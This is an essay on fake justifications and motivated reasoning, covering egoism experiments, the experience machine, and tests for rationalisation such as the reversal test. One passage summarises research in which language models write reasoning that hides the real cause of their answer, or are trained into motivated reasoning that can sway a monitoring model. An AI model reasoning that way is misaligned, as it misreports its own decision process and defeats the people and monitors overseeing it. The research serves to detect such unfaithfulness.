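Other things would score higher. Random noise, for example, scores higher than almost anything else on Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure. A detailed recording of a mother and daughter's life together shows the same faces and the same kitchen again and again, so a program much shorter than the recording could reproduce it, whereas no such shortcut exists for a typical recording of noise. A machine that maximised this kind of complexity would therefore have reason to replace families with random noise.

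The opponent could switch to a measure that gives noise a low score, such as logical depth, which is roughly how long a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. Noise has little depth because the computer only has to copy it out. But the machine could then fill the world with long calculations that have nothing to do with mothers. If the opponent added a bonus for variety, the machine might keep one family as a specimen, or store a recording of one. If the opponent keeps changing the measure until maximizing it would keep families safe, they are choosing the measure because they already love families.

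The opponent imagines a machine searching for complexity, and stops imagining when the machine reaches parental love, because the opponent likes that result. Yudkowsky calls this motivated stopping, although the search is only imaginary. He also calls the argument a fake justification, because the opponent wanted mothers to love their children before asking what would increase complexity.

### Which way the justification runs

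Yudkowsky also objects to the direction of the argument. If the opponent really valued complexity above all, she would say that a mother's love is good because it adds complexity, and that it would matter less if the relationship became simpler. Instead she says that complexity is good because it would protect a mother's love, which makes complexity a means, like penicillin a man wants only for his sister's sake. Yudkowsky says that someone who thinks bananas are the only true good will sell more of them by claiming that they lead to better sex than by claiming that sex is good only when it leads to bananas.

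*Fake Morality* applies the same test to two imaginary philosophers. The first tells people to be selfish, because do-gooders meddle in their neighbours' lives and make everyone unhappy, while the best-paid job is usually the one that does society the most good. The second tells people to be altruistic, because kind people win more cooperation and are happier. The first philosopher justifies selfishness entirely by the good of society, and the second justifies altruism entirely by the good of the individual.

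But people often argue from their listeners' values instead of their own. A doctor who cares about her patient's health may tell him that smoking will spoil his looks, because she knows he is vain. The second philosopher may be an altruist who thinks her audience is selfish. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he says the real altruist is whichever of the two holds doors open for old ladies. A person's conduct is better evidence of what she values than the reasons she gives to others.

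A theorist may also mention love as evidence for her theory. Physicists cite the orbit of Mercury in support of Einstein's theory of gravity, but this doesn't mean they care about gravity only because of Mercury. Similarly, moral philosophers who adjust principles and judgements to fit each other may say that a principle is probably right because it agrees with their conviction that parents should love their children.

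This defence is legitimate, but cases in which love and complexity occur together can't show that love is good *only* because of the complexity it brings, as the theorist claims. She needs cases in which one occurs without the other, and has to persuade people that simple love is worthless or that complexity without love is just as good. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that happiness was the only ultimate good, at least tried to make this kind of argument. He held that when people reflect calmly on why knowledge, beauty or virtue matter, they can justify their importance only by the happiness these things bring to someone.

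### Is everyone secretly selfish?

The man who wanted to convert Yudkowsky could also have replied that he enjoyed trying. People can give this reply about any action, and some take that to prove psychological egoism, the view that everyone's ultimate desires (what Yudkowsky calls terminal values) are for their own benefit. If psychological egoism is true, everyone is already selfish without having to choose to be.

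Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, argued that people's desires can't all come from a desire for their own happiness, because getting something satisfies them only if they already wanted it. They enjoy eating because they are hungry, and enjoy helping a friend because they want the friend to do well. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a man who wants nothing except his own happiness. The man doesn't care about work, sport, music or other people, so it is hard to see what could make him happy. Feinberg also retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to rescue some piglets from drowning and then insisted that he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that the piglets could not have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind unless he cared what happened to them.

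These arguments refute the careless version of egoism. Batson and Shaw's *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) distinguishes the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure, which may be true even of a complete altruist, from the claim that pleasure is always the goal. A careful egoist can still defend the second claim. She grants that people want food before they enjoy eating it, but says they want it because they have learned that eating is pleasant. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson make this reply to Butler in *Unto Others* (1998). Some pleasures, such as the smell of a flower one happens to pass, also don't depend on an earlier desire. So Butler and Feinberg show that people must want things besides pleasure, but not that they want any of those things for their own sake.

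Batson, an American psychologist, spent decades trying to settle the question by experiment. He and Shaw explain his method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds two tickets from her father in her mail, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her behaviour that morning fitted both explanations, but once she could get to the concert without Frank, she lost interest in him. Someone who turns down an easier way to reach her supposed goal probably has a different goal. In Yudkowsky's example, the 5,000 cheap laptops are the easier way.

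### Elaine and the open door

The first selfish goal Batson tested was relief from discomfort. Bernard Mandeville, a contemporary of Butler, said that a person who saves a baby from falling into a fire only spares himself the pain of watching it fall. If so, the rescuer should be just as content to look away.

*Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the main experiment, which Batson and colleagues published in 1981. Students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she tried to do a task. She was clearly suffering, and explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching to take Elaine's place.

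Batson and colleagues told some students that if they refused, they could leave, and told others that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds. They also showed each student a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, that made her values and interests look very similar to the student's own or very different. Earlier research suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them. By empathy, Batson means warm concern for someone else, such as sympathy or compassion, as opposed to feeling upset oneself.

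| Elaine's values and interests | Agreed to help when they could leave | Agreed to help when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Very different from the student's | 18% | 64% |
| Very similar to the student's | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who thought Elaine was different from them left when they could, much as Mandeville would expect. The students who thought she was similar helped whether or not they could leave. With only 11 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in helping among those who thought she was similar, but several later experiments of the same design gave the same pattern. The exception was an experiment in which Batson and colleagues described the shocks as clearly painful, and even students who felt a lot of empathy helped less when they could leave. This result doesn't decide between the two views, because an altruistic desire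 can be real and still be weaker than the wish to avoid pain.

An egoist can answer that leaving would not have ended the distress of students who felt close to Elaine, because they expected to keep thinking about her. Someone who leaves the room while her mother is suffering is still distressed. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this reply in 2009 by leading some people to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. Among people who felt strong empathy, those who expected to forget were about as willing to help as those who expected to remember.

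The egoist can also say that the students were afraid of disapproval. In another experiment, students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would find out if they refused. Among these students, those who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings still offered more time than those who had read her notes objectively.

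Guilt is harder to exclude, because people can't hide a refusal from themselves. Batson and colleagues therefore gave students a good excuse for not helping. They said that anyone who volunteered to take another person's shocks would first have to pass a test, and told some students that most people failed it. A student who only wanted a clear conscience could then volunteer, do badly on purpose and avoid blame. When students believed the test was hard, those with little empathy did worse than when they believed it was easy, while those with a lot of empathy did better, as if they were trying harder to qualify.

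In another experiment, students who felt empathy expected to help someone avoid shocks. Some then learned that the threat had gone away by chance, and they felt as good as the students who had removed it themselves, so they probably weren't after credit for helping. They might still have wanted the pleasure of seeing someone else's relief. Batson and colleagues tested that in 1991 and found that people with high empathy were still willing to help when they expected never to learn the outcome.

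In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued instead that people who feel empathy see something of themselves in the other person, so helping her is partly a way of helping themselves. In their studies, this sense of oneness predicted helping, and empathy added little once they accounted for oneness. But a student who agreed to take Elaine's shocks knew that she herself would feel them. If she counts Elaine's pain as a reason to act, as she does her own, that looks more like caring about Elaine than an alternative to it.

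Part of the dispute concerns which desires are selfish. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, imagines a driver called Nate who sees a woman trapped under a car and immediately wants to save her himself. Sober and Wilson put such desires in a separate category because they mention both the self and another person. May instead classifies them by whose benefit they require. Nate's desire can be satisfied only if the woman benefits, whether or not he does, so by this test it is altruistic. May uses the test to argue that one explanation Sober and Wilson offered on the egoist's behalf is not egoistic.

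*Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) casts some doubt on the idea that empathy generally leads to giving. It describes a game in which one person divides real money with another. Having the first person imagine the other's perspective, a technique Batson often used, did not make her give more. This is less of a problem for Batson's hypothesis, which concerns people in need, and it doesn't help the egoist explain why people helped Elaine.

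Each of these experiments excludes only one selfish goal, and an egoist can always suggest another. But she has to explain one result by fear of guilt and another by fear of haunting memories, and she has to say why people so often pass up the easier way to get what they supposedly want. The evidence makes universal egoism unlikely, though it can't rule it out. Egoism could also be false even if no one were altruistic. Butler pointed out that a vengeful person may want her enemy to suffer even if she gains nothing by it, and that wish benefits neither of them.

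Another argument for egoism is that people came to care about others because their parents rewarded them for it, or because caring helped their ancestors reproduce. But this argument concerns where the desire came from, not what the person now wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sober and Wilson's point that natural selection could favour parents who want their children to do well for the children's own sake. Such parents would spread their genes even if they never thought about doing so.

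### A thousand desires

Parental love is also Yudkowsky's main example in his case against simple utility functions. He says a human brain contains "a thousand shards of desire", which no one has derived from each other or from anything else. A mother doesn't need moral philosophy to conclude that she should love her daughter. He thinks people misunderstand evolutionary psychology when they take it to say that humans try to maximise their genetic fitness, because evolution is a single process that produced many desires, and a desire for fitness isn't one of them.

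He concludes that nobody should expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function, any more than they should expect to compress a large computer file to 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 files, so almost no large file can be compressed that far. But a few long files do have very short descriptions, such as the first million digits of π, which a program of a few lines can print. The fact that people value a great many things doesn't tell us whether morality also has a short description.

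The fact that mothers don't derive their love from a principle is also weak evidence that no such principle exists. Children speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, but linguists can still look for them. Similarly, a simple principle could summarise values that nobody had used it to reach. The better evidence is that simple principles keep giving answers people reject, as complexity did with noise. Yudkowsky predicts that any substitute for a person's actual morality will need endless patches. The failures so far make that a reasonable guess, but they don't prove it.

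He thinks a mistake here could be disastrous, because a superintelligence that lacked just one human value might create a world worse than death. He mentions Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots keep people safe and comfortable but leave them no control over their own lives. How much harm a missing value does depends on how values combine. Suppose one life scores 8 each for love, comfort and freedom, and another scores 10 for love, 10 for comfort and 0 for freedom. A machine that counts only love and comfort will choose the second, by 20 points to 16. If the three values add up, the person gets a life worth 20 instead of 24, a modest loss. If they multiply, because none is worth much without the others, the person gets a life worth 0 instead of 512. For the result to be worse than death, the lack of freedom would have to be a harm in itself.

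### Happiness and the experience machine

When a principle conflicts with a person's values, the values may be what's mistaken. One reader of *Fake Utility Functions* recommended reducing one's morality to as few values as possible, then examining where the short version seems wrong. The reader often found that the short version was right and the original morality needed to change.

Hedonistic utilitarians take this view. They hold that happiness is the only thing good in itself and that the right act is the one that produces the most of it. The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Yudkowsky's essay on their behalf, pointing out that few utilitarians think people aim only at happiness. They think happiness is what makes a life go well, whatever the person aims at. For example, a brain injury might make someone sincerely want to lose her friends, her knowledge and her happiness. She would value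 these losses, but they would not be good for her. Yudkowsky answered that if he aims at things besides happiness, and thinks it morally important to do so, he sees no reason to accept that only happiness is good for him.

Ord's distinction protects hedonism from much of the evidence so far. If the students who helped Elaine cared about her for her own sake, that refutes a claim about motives that hedonists don't have to make. But hedonists do need some reason to believe that only happiness is good, and it is hard to see what that reason could be if people's considered judgements about good lives don't count.

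The most famous of these judgements concerns a machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which could give a person any experiences she wanted. She could float in a tank and seem to write a great novel or make a friend, without knowing that none of it was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. Yudkowsky reports making a similar judgement in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, on Read the Sequences. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day provide the joy of scientific discovery more effectively than science does, and Yudkowsky said that he would make sure never to take them.

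A hedonist can reply that people refuse the machine for reasons other than valuing reality. They may worry that it will break down, or just dislike giving up the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Of those told that they were rich artists in Monaco in real life, only about half wanted to leave. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have chosen it. Still, about half were willing to leave even though it meant losing everyone they thought they knew. The result weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't show that only experience matters.

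Some hedonists also try to explain why people would care about reality if it weren't good in itself. They say that real achievements and real friends usually bring more lasting pleasure than illusions do, so people learn to want the real thing and keep wanting it even when it no longer brings more pleasure. In the same way, a miser may first want money for what it can buy and then come to love money itself. This explanation concedes that people now value reality for its own sake, so it can help a hedonist only with the question of what is good for people. But evolution presumably made pleasure attractive by attaching it to things that helped people's ancestors survive, and if that kind of history discredits the desire for reality, it is not obvious why it wouldn't also discredit the desire for pleasure.

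A hedonist can also accept the machine, saying that discovery matters only for the joy it brings and that people should take a pill if it brings more joy. Yudkowsky demands this direction of argument, which is equivalent to saying that sex is good only when it leads to bananas. He remarks that people who go this far are in trouble but at least won't convince anyone else. This joke doesn't refute hedonism, which has convinced some thoughtful people. Cooijmans, a declared hedonistic utilitarian, answers Yudkowsky in *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2014).

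A hedonist who would enter the experience machine, as her principle requires, isn't offering a fake justification. That charge may apply to one who insists that the machine could never make people *truly* happy, because true happiness requires real friends. She seems to care about the friends and to be redefining happiness to include them, as the other theorist redefined complexity. Her defence is evidence of what she values, but hedonism could still be correct, since someone else might defend it better. The case against complexity doesn't depend on its defender either, because a machine that maximised complexity would have reason to turn families into noise even if the person who proposed the principle had never cared about anything else.

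## How can one tell a real optimisation from an argument built for its conclusion?

Nozick's experience machine separates having real friends from enjoying their company, which usually come together, so that people can find out which they want. Someone can test a policy in a similar way by changing one thing, such as the options, the evidence or the stated reason, and seeing whether the choice changes too. A test may examine whether a policy is good or how it was chosen, since people sometimes give fake justifications for sound policies.

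### Searching again

The most thorough test is to hide which option is recommended and search again. The person defending the policy first writes down her criterion. Someone who doesn't know which option she favours then describes the options without naming them, and she scores the descriptions before learning which one is hers. If her option comes seventh out of ten, she probably didn't use the criterion to choose it.

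It is hard for someone to compare options neutrally when she can recognise her favourite. Yudkowsky notes on Read the Sequences that a Christian would struggle to read the Bible neutrally. Removing the title wouldn't help much, since most believers would recognise the Psalms at once. She could also choose a criterion that suits her favourite. People evaluating police chiefs did this until they had to commit to a criterion in advance. Whoever draws up the list of options can also fill it with weak rivals.

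The result also depends on luck. If two options are equally good, an honest second search will reverse their order about half the time, so a favourite that drops from first to second has hardly failed the test. As in the coincidence argument, coming first is stronger evidence when the list is long.

A quicker test is to look for one option that takes less money or effort and serves the criterion at least as well. *SotW*, a post from the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills, describes Lucy, who sees a large chocolate cake in a shop window and announces that she will eat it all to support the sugar industry. One reader suggested asking her whether giving the industry money would help it more. If the cake costs $40 and contains a dollar's worth of sugar, she could do more for the industry with a $5 gift and keep the other $35. Batson used the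 same idea in experiments that offered people an easier way to reach a selfish goal.

Lucy may simply not have thought of the gift, so her reaction when someone suggests it is more informative than her failure to mention it. She may also have more than one goal. A man who says he cycles to work for the exercise could get it more cheaply by running round the park, but that wouldn't get him to the office. He has left out a reason rather than made one up. People can also defeat this test by holding every alternative to a higher standard than their own policy, for instance by demanding a randomised trial of a rival charity when nobody has run one on theirs.

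### Looking at what is easy to find

One can check for motivated stopping by listing what could be learned in the next half hour and asking why nobody has looked. Yudkowsky's examples on Read the Sequences include visiting a website, considering the reply to a counter-argument, and spending five minutes by the clock trying to think of a better option. Suppose a donor is about to give away $10,000, and half an hour's reading has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a charity that does twice as much good. The reading is worth about $500 to her cause, so if she skips it, she needs some explanation other than the value of her time.

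Yudkowsky expects motivated stopping wherever doing something feels good in itself, because finding out how well the plan worked could spoil the feeling. A donor who has supported a charity for ten years without opening one of its reports may be an example, but she may also be busy or not know that the reports exist. She could also satisfy the test without learning much, if she filtered her evidence by looking up the charity's benefits and reading three articles praising it. It is better to start with the sources most likely to contain bad news, such as an independent review.

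### Naming a finding in advance

Another test is to write down, before looking at the evidence, which finding would change the choice. A head teacher who supports a reading programme might write that she will drop it unless pupils improve by at least three points more than a comparable class. If she cannot think of any result that would make her drop it, her decision does not depend on the evaluation.

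Her expectations also have to be consistent. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that the programme works. She thinks there is a 75 per cent chance of a good result, which would raise her confidence to 80 per cent. Then a bad result must lower it to 40 per cent, because

0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70

Suppose someone is about 70 per cent confident, and expects a good result to reassure her but a bad one to leave her confidence unchanged. She has made a mistake. Either the good result should reassure her less than she thinks, or the bad one should worry her more. The Center for Applied Rationality makes the general point that a rational agent can't look for evidence in order to move her beliefs in a direction chosen beforehand. One of its instructors tests herself informally by imagining that someone is about to look up the answer on the internet and noticing whether her opinion changes.

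The head teacher can pass the test dishonestly by naming a finding that will never occur, such as every pupil's score halving, or by raising objections to the comparison class once the results are in. But a doctor may honestly say that nothing she could read next week would change her mind about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because she has already seen the studies that could have changed it. In her case, one should ask which past results would have changed her conclusion.

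### Taking away the stated reason

One test is to suppose that the stated reason no longer holds, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the choice would change. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky doubts that people who dismiss his ideas about artificial intelligence because he has no doctorate would agree with him if he got one. A reader of the cake story proposed imagining that the sugar industry was thriving and the broccoli industry was in trouble. If Lucy still wants the cake and has no appetite for broccoli, concern for struggling industries probably wasn't her reason.

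However, a reason can be genuine even if the choice would survive without it. Lucy might care about the sugar industry and like cake, and either might be enough to make her buy it. To distinguish the possibilities, one has to take away the suspected motive as well:

| Why Lucy wants the cake | Would she eat it if the industry were thriving? | Would she eat it if it tasted of cardboard? |
|---|---|---|
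| Only to help the industry | No | Yes |
| Only for the taste | Yes | No |
| Both, and either would be enough | Yes | Yes |
| Both, and she needs both | No | No |

A more serious problem is that Lucy has to predict her own behaviour, and she may be as wrong about that as some people in the lifeboat experiment seem to have been about the effect of the victim's race. Seeing what she does when a shop offers her a cardboard cake would be better evidence than her prediction.

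A person can answer a question for the first time only once, so experiments on people usually compare groups. But experimenters can ask a language model, a program that generates text, the same question repeatedly and change only one suspected cause. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a design that asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that one answer is correct. If the answer follows the hint but the model's written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning leaves out part of what produced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), looked for this kind of mismatch in 15 leading models without planting hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than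 X. Arcuschin and colleagues think several lines of evidence point to rationalisation, in which the wording favours one answer and the model then writes reasoning to support it, though the model might instead have retrieved different facts each time.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) induced motivated reasoning by rewarding a small model for recommending safe options over gambles, then giving it written principles that favoured taking risks. As training continued, it increasingly recommended the safe option anyway and distorted the principles to justify it. A model rewarded for recommending gambles did the reverse when the principles favoured caution. In the main version, the instructions told the model to state the answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which invites reasoning backwards. The pattern usually appeared without that step too,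 though less smoothly. A larger model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale, and its ratings were within a point of one researcher's on 46 of 50 examples. Seeing such reasoning could lead a small monitoring model to approve an answer that it had correctly rejected without it. Even asking for reasons can affect the choice. In the housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking for a rationale first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices.

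### The reversal test

People can also invent reasons for leaving things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Some customers may have adapted to the service they had, for example by buying a generator, but such a large difference is hard to explain without some attachment to the familiar.

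The test applies when someone thinks that raising or lowering some quantity would make things worse overall. One asks her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord apply this to a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Most people who think raising it would have bad consequences would presumably also object to lowering it. This commits them to the view that people happen to have about the right amount. A quantity that can take many values usually has only a few local optima, so it would be surprising if the present value were one of them by accident.

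It may not be an accident, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to meet the challenge:

- Evolution may have found the best value. This is a good argument about the size of the human heart relative to the body, but a poor one about people's taste for sugar, which evolved when food was scarce.
- Changing may cost more than it gains. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch.
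- The change may be risky, with little to gain and a great deal to lose. But uncertainty alone isn't enough, since the results could also be better than expected.
- The benefits may go to people who would not otherwise exist. On some ethical views, there is no general duty to create people with better lives, or to turn existing people into very different ones.

They think none of the four succeeds against raising intelligence. To deal with the burdens of making the change, they add a second story. A chemical contaminates the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before. Adding poison to the water to prevent this would be absurd. Yet anyone who thinks higher intelligence would be harmful, and not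 just burdensome to bring about, seems to have a reason to add it.

The test is useful only for quantities that can go up or down, so it can't help someone choose between a museum and a hospital. Bostrom and Ord say it is also less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. It is also less useful when someone has already searched for the best value. A man who has tried several thermostat settings and settled on 20 degrees will reasonably object to both 18 and 22. Finally, the test is aimed at people who resist change, so someone who wants change for its own sake and invents benefits to justify it can pass easily.

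### Do remedies work?

A looser test than Bostrom and Ord's, covered in *reversal tests in argument and debate*, is to ask whether one would accept the same reasoning if it supported the other side. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried a similar remedy. In one experiment people judged new evidence on a social issue, and in another they tested an impression of someone's personality. Some were told to consider the opposite, for instance by asking whether they would have rated a study as highly if it had come out the other way. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Unlike a wish to be fair, the instruction gives people something specific to do differently.

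But people may become more moderate without reasoning any better. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* points out that when people think of an opposing possibility, they may just settle on a view between the two. Suppose a donor is 90 per cent confident in a charity's figures and drops to 70 per cent after considering that they might be wrong. That makes her more accurate if about 70 per cent of such figures are sound, but less accurate if 90 per cent are.

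Later results for this remedy have been modest. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high figure that tended to pull their ratings up. Considering the opposite lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5 to 68.2 per cent. Both reductions are significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. Service ratings showed no reliable difference.

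Teaching people about biases in general also helps a little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained student ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained ones. All the studies had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, so the true benefit may be smaller.

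A course that drills a few specific rules may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in a critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes, using a total of 397 students. One of the rules was not to ignore opportunity costs, meaning what one gives up by not taking the best alternative. The teacher might introduce it with the example of someone who may keep one of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first, and takes it without looking in the other two. The students spent the rest of the term applying the rules to harder cases.

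The class reduced four biases, including the neglect of opportunity costs, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the benefit was still there 16 months later. An effect of that size would put the typical trained student ahead of nearly 80 per cent of untrained students. The class did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The students were in existing classes, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the training, though both took the same test at the start. The friend's defence of the jewelled laptop also neglects opportunity costs, but a student who has learned to spot this mistake in a survey question can still overlook it when she wants the laptop.

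*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* cites some evidence that training carries over to decisions where nobody mentions bias. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues trained 290 graduate students either before or after they worked on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Those trained beforehand were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. However, the students had no personal stake in the launch, so this is better evidence about careless reasoning than about motivated reasoning.

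A recent trial with police officers gives more reason for caution. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German officers a case based on a Dutch murder for which a court had convicted an innocent man. After they had first analysed the case, the officers learned that the suspect could not have reached the park before 17:27, which left him at most seven minutes to find two children, attack them and escape. Some then had to list how this evidence supported their analysis, while others had to list how it contradicted their analysis.

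About 84 per cent of the officers followed their instruction, and those who looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that could prove them wrong. But they were no less inclined to think the man guilty, and average ratings of his guilt ranged only from 42.0 to 44.7 out of 100 across the four groups. In a pilot study, other people who had not seen the new evidence gave an average of 51, so the evidence may already have reduced everyone's suspicion and left less for the instruction to reduce. The pilot group also thought an unknown culprit almost as likely, which suggests that there wasn't much bias to correct. Still, the officers showed that people can list evidence against their view when told to without becoming less confident in it.

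### Testing as a formality

Dutch police responded to the real case by having an outside investigator challenge the team's theory. According to Lenz and colleagues, this can encourage reflection, but the effects are subtle and depend on how open the team leader is to criticism. A leader who has already made up his mind can listen to the challenge without reconsidering the theory.

Someone defending a policy can also choose the tests after seeing which ones it passes. Suppose a bad policy has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests. It then has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least one, and its defender can leave out the tests it failed. She can prevent this by deciding beforehand which tests to use and what result would count as failure. Having someone with no interest in the outcome run the tests also helps.

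The tests do more harm than good if she applies them only to policies she dislikes. The Center for Applied Rationality warns that someone who looks for flaws selectively becomes worse at reasoning with every new kind of flaw she learns to spot. The opposite mistake is to suspect oneself endlessly. One reader of the cake story recommended always assuming that one is rationalising and listing the ways this might be so. Another worried that the exercise would give people practice at inventing bad reasons. Yudkowsky has also seen people become so suspicious of rationalisation that no amount of evidence or sound argument could reassure them, so an honest person with a good policy must be able to pass the tests.

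### A gift to the museum

Suppose a woman who has supported her town's museum for years says that giving it her next $10,000 would reduce suffering more than giving the money anywhere else, because the museum comforts lonely visitors. The figures in this example are invented.

She begins with the criterion, before comparing any options. She decides to count days of severe human suffering prevented, anywhere in the world, and to count the relief of a lonely afternoon as a tenth of a day. She also writes down that she will move the money if another option scores higher once she has checked the figures. Since she would recognise the museum in any description, she asks a colleague who has never been there to suggest rivals and make the first estimates:

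| Use of $10,000 | Estimate | Days of severe suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 400 lonely visits × 0.1 day | 40 |
| Home nursing for dying people | 100 days of care × 1 day | 100 |
| Operations for a painful condition in poor countries | 20 operations × 300 days × 60% success | 3,600 |

Next she checks quickly for evidence that could change the ranking. An independent review suggests that the operations succeed only 30 per cent of the time, which halves their score to 1,800. They still prevent 45 times as much suffering as the museum. For the museum to match the operations, each visit would have to relieve four and a half days of severe suffering, which even she doesn't believe.

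She could have gone through the same steps without any risk that the museum would lose. She might have compared it with an opera house and a sailing club, counted every visitor's enjoyment as relief from suffering, and stopped when the museum came first. She would still have had a criterion, a list and a table, but she would not have done a search that could change her mind.

If she wants this gift to reduce suffering, she should now switch to the operations. She may be sorry about the museum, but her stated criterion will have determined where the money goes.

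She may instead find that she doesn't want to switch. When she imagines that the museum comforts nobody, she still wants to support it, because her father took her there on Sundays and she would hate the town to lose it. That is a second value, and it isn't dishonest to have one. She could give $3,000 to repair the museum's roof and $7,000 for operations. The $3,000 could otherwise have prevented about 530 days of suffering, and she can decide whether the museum is worth that much to her without pretending that the roof is the best way to relieve suffering.

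Or she may keep her choice for a new reason. When she calls the museum to check its visitor numbers, the director tells her about a clinic for people in chronic pain that is about to lose its rooms. The clinic has staff and funding, and it could move into the museum's empty wing if she gave $10,000 for wiring and a ramp. The move would prevent 6,000 days of severe pain. She thinks there is an even chance that the clinic would find other rooms without her help, so she counts the gift as preventing 3,000 days, well above the 1,800 for the operations. Her remark about lonely visitors was still a fake justification, but the clinic is a genuine reason if she would send the money elsewhere after learning that it had found other rooms.

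However, she learned about the clinic because she rang the museum, and she hasn't rung the charity that pays for the operations. The charity might have a donor who will match every gift, which would raise its score from 1,800 to 3,600 and put it ahead again. She should ring it too before she decides.
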